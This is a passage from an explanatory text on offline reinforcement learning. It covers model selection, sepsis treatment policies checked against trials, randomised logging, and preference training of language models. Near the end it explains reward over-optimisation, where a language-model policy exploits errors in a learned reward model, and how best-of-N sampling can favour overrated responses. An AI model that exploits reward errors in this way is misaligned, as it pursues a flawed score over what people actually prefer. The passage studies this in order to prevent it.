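|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Wrong function | 3.6 | 6 | 2 | 6.6 |

The wrong function scores better because of the variance term that earlier ruled out minimising the Bellman error directly. The correct function predicts 4.5 at the first visit, which is the right average, but the target in each record is either 9 or 0.

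One usual remedy is to fit a separate regression that estimates each candidate's Bellman error, but that regression has settings to tune. The earlier remedy estimates the variance with a second class of functions. It requires completeness, which two candidates alone rarely satisfy.

### Grouping records by what the candidates predict

The *batch value-function tournament*, or BVFT, builds the extra class from the candidates. Given two candidates, it puts two records in the same group if each candidate gives them nearly the same value. It then replaces the targets within each group by their average and measures how far each candidate is from these averages.

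In the example, the three kinds of record form three groups, and averaging within each group removes the chance variation that distorted the simple score. The correct function's average targets are 4.5, 10 and 0, so its error is 0. The wrong function is off by 4 for recovered patients and by 2 for the others, so its average squared error is 5.

The grouping also works beyond this example. Since one candidate is correct, the true values are nearly constant within each group, so the averages can represent them. Averaging never increases the largest difference between two functions, and the Bellman update shrinks that difference by a factor of γ, so repeated fitting converges to a single answer. The linear fit in the earlier two-state example lacked this property.

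With returns between 0 and 10 and a grid of 0.5, there are at most 400 groups, however many patients the log contains. For more than two candidates, BVFT compares every pair and picks the candidate whose largest error is smallest. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the errors have an exact formula and that the computation grows with the number of records times the square of the number of candidates.

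*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* suggests running the tournament on the outputs of different algorithms, assuming only that one of them is close to Q*. It calls this hardly an assumption, since if every output is bad, no choice among them will help. But pessimistic methods deliberately understate values where data are scarce, so a method could produce an excellent policy without estimating Q* closely. BVFT can also select an estimate of Q^π for a fixed policy π, which avoids this problem but requires a separate tournament for each policy.

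The coverage condition is harder to accept. Grouping creates an artificial process in which a patient who enters a group continues as a random logged member of that group. The log must cover what π would do in this process, for every grouping the tournament creates. Ordinary coverage does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with conditions that no treatment at the clinic can produce, C(π) is at most 16, but all conditions have the same value, so BVFT puts them in one group. Patients in the artificial process then reach outcome Z, for which the log has no records, and the condition fails.

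The grid size is also a setting. If most groups contain only one record, averaging has no effect and the original bias returns. If the groups are too large, the candidates become hard to tell apart. Because of this compromise, halving BVFT's error can take 16 times as many records, compared with four times for most statistical estimates.

### Tournaments without groups

Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed LSTD-Tournament, which has the usual rate and no grid. For every candidate Q_i, it multiplies the difference between value and target by another candidate's value and averages over the log:

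score of Q_i = max_k |average of Q_k(s,a) × (Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s′,π))|

The differences are not squared, so chance variation averages out. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one scores 10. The guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly multiples of each other, which is common among networks that differ only slightly in their settings.

In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) multiply by the difference Q_i − Q_j instead. If Q_j is correct, this difference is the error of Q_i, so the score is large where Q_i is wrong. They subtract a penalty in case no candidate is correct, and prove that the winner is nearly as accurate as the best candidate. The simplest version still needs a condition on how the Bellman update behaves under the logged data. Another version replaces that condition with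 ratios of d^π to μ, but the user then has to estimate those ratios and select among the estimates. On a simulated hopping robot, the simplest version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, and on a second benchmark the two were about equal.

### How much published scores owe to tuning

Researchers rarely face this problem in their own experiments because they usually tune their methods in the simulator, as NEUBAY's developers did. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier methods often relied on extensive, undocumented online evaluation. It proposes a protocol that reports how much live testing went into each score.

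*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how much tuning improves results. It covers 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually 200 per algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, it compares the tuned policies with the original programs, run with the recommended or closest available settings. The tuned policies did much better, and the ranking of the algorithms changed. Implicit Q-learning, for example, overtook an older algorithm that restricts actions to those in the data. Simple imitation of the logged decisions, which often ranks near the bottom of published comparisons, became much more competitive. A published ranking may therefore reflect how carefully researchers tuned each method.

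A clinic cannot expect to match the scores that researchers get by tuning in a simulator. Suppose 200 settings produce policies whose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best policy scores about 27 points above the mean, and researchers can use the simulator to find it. A clinic that picks a setting at random can expect only the mean score. If it picks by an offline estimate whose correlation with the true scores is 0.5, it can expect to score about 14 points above the mean, which is half the researchers' gain.

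Some offline estimates rank policies usefully. Omi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Paine and others, who trained 2,560 policies on ten control tasks and found that fitted-Q evaluation could often rank them without further live testing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies that hold buses at stops to keep the buses evenly spaced, instead selects settings by the average value that the learner's own network predicts at the end of training. This needs no extra computation, but overestimating a policy's value raises its rank as much as a real improvement does.

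Live trials remain the more reliable check when they are feasible. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared choosing a trained policy by an off-policy estimate with testing all the policies live, each with an equal share of a fixed interaction budget. Live testing led to better choices, mainly because the budgets of 160,000 and 320,000 interactions were large enough for reliable estimates. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a month would need more than 13 years to reach the smaller budget, and every visit would follow an untried policy.

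## How practitioners choose which guarantee to ask for

Some of the best-known attempts to learn a treatment policy from records come from intensive care. Many concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise a sepsis patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

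### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They estimated the effect of each combination in each state from about 13,700 admissions in Boston, divided into four-hour steps. They left out transitions recorded fewer than five times and computed the best policy in the resulting model.

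The paper's evidence is about improvement on clinicians, although its title refers to optimal treatment. The researchers built 500 such models and estimated each policy's return on held-out patients with a form of importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound and evaluated it on records from 128 other hospitals. Its estimated return there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

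Ignoring discounting, these returns correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. A fall that large should arouse suspicion because, as Komorowski and colleagues themselves note, every new sepsis treatment in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce deaths.

The log contained little data to support either guarantee. The Boston admissions provide roughly 200,000 steps for 18,750 state-dose pairs, or about ten steps per pair. A death rate of 19% estimated from ten patients has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and the method applied no penalty for this uncertainty. In the other hospitals, patients received the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If agreement at one step were independent of agreement at the next, fewer than one of the 79,073 admissions would match the policy for 14 steps in a row. Real agreement is more persistent, but the estimate still relies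 on a small and unusual part of the log.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues ran a smaller version of the analysis and found that the same kind of estimate usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for a no-drug policy discards everyone who received a drug, so only the healthiest patients remain. They added that their own policy cannot benefit from this because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did.

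The reply explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the estimate can favour a policy because of which patients' treatment happens to match it. The estimate for a policy that prescribes vasopressors could be raised in the same way if the patients whose doses match it are already recovering.

Komorowski and colleagues also responded to the criticism that the policy recommends untried treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians' decisions matched the recommended one. That threshold is only slightly above the 4% expected from choosing at random among the 25 treatment combinations. In the other 237 states, clinicians chose the recommended treatment in at most 5% of their decisions.

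To check the model, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This check is similarly limited because it shows only that the model reproduces current practice, which the log covers by definition. It does not test the model's predictions for the new policy.

The reply describes the system as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. A later randomised trial compared restricted with liberal fluids in patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. Mortality was 0.9 percentage points lower with restricted fluids, with a 95% interval from 4.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The trial did not test the AI Clinician's individual recommendations, but its result does not support a large benefit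 from using less fluid.

Some of the same researchers later studied limits on harm. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician against four hazards they had defined in advance. Doctors can agree on a list of dangerous decisions much more easily than on the optimal dose.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) took on the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, using data from 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule. The rule chooses between only two actions each hour, starting vasopressin or not, so the log covers single decisions far better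 than in the AI Clinician.

The study again presented its rule as optimal and supported this with comparisons to clinicians. In 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87%, while doctors gave it to 31%, and would have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule's estimated return was higher than the doctors', and the odds of death were 19% lower in hours when the doctors' action matched the rule.

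Coverage was weaker than the two-action design suggests, because a policy here is a choice of when to start treatment. Doctors started in exactly the recommended hour in 338 patients, 14% of those both the doctors and the rule would treat and about 4% of all those the rule would treat. The lower odds of death also reflect every hour in which the rule advised waiting and the doctor waited, so they do not estimate mortality in a hospital that followed the rule.

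The result was also fragile. It lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole result if it raised both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of death by 46%. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either might have an effect that large.

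In The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a 2025 appraisal for intensive-care doctors, Hrishee Vaidya found a problem with the reward that more data would not fix. The reward gives one point for each hour of survival and subtracts 20 for a death, so a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. A patient who dies after 100 hours scores far more than either. A policy could be exactly optimal for this reward and still not save the most lives. Vaidya also notes that the learning method, fitted Q iteration, did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

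Other observers were cautious. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (2025) describes another study of hospital records, which linked survival to how severe the shock was when vasopressin began, not to the timing itself.

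A randomised trial arrived in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026), Peltan and colleagues compared two hospital-wide strategies in 3,959 patients. One recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached a low dose, and the other waited until the dose was four times as high. The results can be set beside the OVISS figures:

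| | Earlier start | Later start |
|---|---|---|
| OVISS, median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 (rule) | 0.37 (doctors) |
| Trial, median dose of other vasopressors before the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Trial, deaths within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

The trial therefore tested a change in timing about as large as the one OVISS recommended, and found no clear benefit. If it had assigned individual patients to two equal groups, the 95% interval would run from about 4 points fewer deaths to 2 points more. The true interval is probably wider, because the trial assigned whole hospitals. A modest benefit remains possible, and so does a benefit from the rule's finer distinctions between patients, which the trial did not test. Peltan told Europa Press' *Sepsis* that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive drug.

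Rawat distinguishes a culture of inference, in which researchers ask whether data can tell the true explanation from its rivals, from a culture of control, in which they ask how to act well and usually have a simulator to practise on. The sepsis studies applied algorithms from the culture of control to a problem of inference. Newer algorithms do not change this. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses. The algorithm's pessimism offers some protection against rarely tried doses, but none against errors caused by hidden reasons for the doctors' choices. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most such results as hypotheses rather than prescriptions.

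### Advice that doctors may ignore

A hospital would probably show a learned policy's recommendation to a doctor, who would then decide on the treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied both the recommendations and how doctors responded to them.

On 6,928 held-out patients, the model's policy had an estimated return 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose viable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points lower than the clinicians', and for patients with abnormal values in several organ systems it was 2.98 points lower. Neither loss is statistically significant on its own, but the model did significantly worse in each group than in the remaining patients, a difference that a guarantee about the average return would not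 have shown.

The model did worse where treatments varied most, even though variation gives a log coverage. One possible explanation is that doctors vary their treatment in difficult cases because of things they notice but do not record. Such variation adds different actions to the log but does not make the comparison between them fair.

Sivaraman and colleagues gave six difficult cases to 228 critical-care doctors and had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Without advice, the doctors chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time.

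| Form of advice | Optimal choices by doctors | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who received recommendations that were usually wrong did no worse on average than unaided doctors. They may have done better, but the difference was not statistically significant. When a recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a neighbouring dose, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than doses further from the recommendation. A few doctors said the advice had made them look at the patient again.

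The doctors also followed bad recommendations about as readily as good ones, so they did not reliably filter out the bad ones. A guarantee is difficult to obtain because the policy in use is whatever doctors do after seeing the advice, which is neither the model's policy nor the doctors' own. Hospital logs from before the system was introduced contain no records of how doctors respond to its advice.

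### Paying for variation

Websites that choose which articles, products or advertisements to show can improve the data they log. Jiang and Xie write that in single-step problems, companies commonly make a small share of their choices uniformly at random so that they can later use the log to evaluate other policies.

Suppose a site shows each visitor one of 20 articles. Visitors click on the best one 5% of the time and on an average one 3% of the time. If the site picks an article at random on 5% of visits and shows the best one otherwise, its click rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, or one click in 50. Every article then has at least a 0.25% chance of appearing on each visit, so no new policy can make any choice more than 400 times as likely as it was when the data was logged. A million visits give each article about 2,500 random views.

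Full randomisation would lower this ratio from 400 to 20, but it would lose 40% of the clicks. Randomising a small share of views loses just as many clicks per random view but spreads the loss over a longer time, which suits a site with a million visits a day. With the same share, a clinic with 1,000 patients a month and four treatments would gain only about 12 random records per treatment each month.

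The site's operators also know the probability of every choice it made, so no hidden factor can distort the weights. This matters as much as the coverage. The hospital logs behind the sepsis studies had plenty of variation, but nobody knew what caused it.

Practitioners can limit random choices to a small range around the current setting. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on the search engine Bing that randomized the threshold an advertisement has to reach to appear above the search results. On a small part of the traffic, the threshold was multiplied by a random number close to 1. A log of this kind can show, at little cost, what a slightly higher threshold would earn, but not the effect of one ten times as high. It therefore supports a guarantee of improvement near the current setting, but not one of overall optimality.

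In medicine, randomisation needs ethical approval, but it can fit into routine care. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* lists a pilot study that uses prompts in the hospital's record system to assign patients to early or standard vasopressin. A log from such a study would come with known probabilities for this decision, which OVISS had to study without them.

### A controller that can hand back

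Operators of machines often keep the old controller running alongside the new one. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes how Google introduced a learned system for cooling its data centres. At first it only made recommendations, which human operators carried out. Later it controlled the cooling directly and chose new settings every five minutes.

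DeepMind's system for controlling cooling at Google discarded actions whose effects it was unsure about and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could take over at any time, returning the cooling to its conventional rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. DeepMind reported energy savings that grew from about 12% to about 30% over some months. The operators wanted the policy to stay within limits and use less energy than before, which did not require showing that it was optimal.

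Deploying in stages limits how many failures occur before someone notices. Suppose a new controller fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and a company has 100 plants. Running it in one plant for a month has about an even chance of revealing the fault. Running it in ten plants for a month will almost certainly reveal it, while causing about seven failures. If the company starts with all 100 plants, it should expect about 72 failures in the same month.

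A fallback protects only against damage that it can still undo. When a server room gets too warm, the old rules still have time to cool it, but returning to the old prescription does not reverse an insulin overdose. The fallback may also have to take over in situations that it never produced itself. If the new controller lets the room get much hotter than the old one ever did, the log has no records of how the old rules perform at those temperatures.

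### Language models and fixed preferences

Developers often train language models on a fixed log of comparisons. The state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and each record shows which of two responses a person preferred. Training starts from a reference model π_ref and seeks to maximize how strongly people would prefer the model's responses, minus β times the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref.

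One approach first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then repeatedly samples responses from the language model and adjusts it. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling. It fits the policy π straight to the recorded choices, with σ the logistic function:

Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)])

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs a log that covers every policy, while the sampling approach needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. A prompt with three possible responses shows why:

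| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 66.6% | 2% |
| B | 49.95% | 33.3% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% |

If the log consists of 200 pairs drawn from the reference, C has a 67% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the formula involves only A and B. Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so they fit the log equally well and DPO does not favor Policy 1. A method that samples from Policy 2 would draw C almost every time and measure a KL divergence of 6.6, compared with 0.06 for Policy 1. Song and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that learns preferences from the log but estimates the KL penalty from fresh samples.

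Sampling does not help if the reward model itself overrates C. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the logarithmic KL penalty is then too weak to prevent *over-optimisation*, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. Huang and colleagues replace log z in the DPO formula with z + log z, where z is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). To make C 970 times as likely as before, the reward model must then overrate it by about 976β instead of 6.9β, relative to a response whose probability stays the same. They prove that their method needs coverage only of the policy it competes with, even though it never samples.

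The same weakness appears without any retraining when a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. If the reward model overrates C, this does little harm with N = 10, because C is among the 10 responses only 1% of the time. With N = 1,000, C is among them 63% of the time, and it is chosen whenever it appears. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that too large an N leads to this kind of failure and gives a pessimistic alternative that does not get worse with more samples. Guarantees from 2026, such as Liu and colleagues' for regularised learning, still require coverage.

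Developers of chat models have an advantage over hospitals because they can generate new responses at little cost and have people rate them before any user sees them. For ordinary chat, they can reasonably aim for the best policy the data cover and check it with new responses. Where a single response could do serious harm, an average preference score is the wrong measure, and the developer needs a separate limit on harm.

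### What decides the choice

The cases differ most in their worst outcomes, which range from a missed click on a dull article to a death from a wrong dose. If the worst outcome is severe and irreversible, a high average return cannot make up for it, so the deployer needs a limit on harm in addition to any guarantee about return.

A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is useful only if the baseline is acceptable. Google's conventional cooling rules worked, so returning to them was safe. In the experiment with difficult sepsis cases, unaided doctors together chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case. Current practice in such cases mixes good and bad decisions, so a policy that matches its average could still be worse than the best doctors.

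A guarantee of near-optimal performance requires a log in which the actions vary, and the reasons for the variation matter as much as its amount. Ten per cent of choices made at random can be more useful than fifty per cent made by doctors for reasons they did not record. If the logged actions hardly vary, small trials are the only way to learn more, and the deployer should ask whether they are possible before choosing an algorithm.

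The choice of guarantee also depends on who bears the loss. A website that randomises its articles bears most of the loss itself. In a hospital, the patients bear the risk, while the hospital and future patients share the benefit. A guarantee about average performance is easier to defend when the same people gain and lose over many decisions. When the losses fall on one group, that group needs its own guarantee.

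| Situation | Guarantee to ask for | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap and the log varies for known reasons | Close to the best policy the log covers | Confirm the result in a live test |
| Errors are cheap but the log hardly varies | None yet | Randomise a small share of decisions |
| Errors are severe and current practice is acceptable | No worse than current practice, plus a limit on harm | Check how often the log shows each proposed change |
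| Errors are severe and current practice is itself harmful | A limit on harm that does not depend on the baseline, then the best return within it | Look for evidence from outside the log |
| A fallback can take over in time | A limit on harm, then improvement in stages | Test the fallback from the states the new policy reaches |
| Losses fall on an identifiable group | No loss for that group | Estimate the return separately for each group |
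| The log hardly varies and trials are impossible | None beyond current practice | Record decisions and their reasons better |

### The cost of waiting

Practitioners who demand proof before any change treat current practice as harmless. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with septic shock a year, of whom 33% die, and a better policy would lower this to 31%. Each year of delay then means 20 more deaths. A trial would need about 17,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this hospital would take 17 years to see that many.

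The usual standard of proof also involves a value judgement. If a clinic adopts a policy only when it believes the chance of a loss is at most 5%, and possible gains and losses are equally large, it treats a loss as 19 times as important as a gain. That weighting may be right when the clinic itself would cause an irreversible injury, but it is harder to justify when patients die under either policy and nobody has good evidence for the current one.

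The vasopressin studies, by contrast, show the risk of acting on an offline estimate. A hospital that adopted the OVISS rule in 2025 would have given a costly drug to nearly three times as many patients, and the trial a year later found no clear benefit from starting early. Offline estimates in medicine have often been too optimistic, so a clinic should discount them heavily before comparing gains with losses.

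A clinic can give the new policy to a random half of its patients instead of adopting it fully or waiting. It then gets half of the expected benefit at once, which is 10 lives a year if the policy is as good as hoped. If the policy is worse, only half of the patients are exposed to it. Several hospitals that do this together can reach 17,000 patients in a few years, and their shared log will contain data from both policies, each assigned with a known probability.
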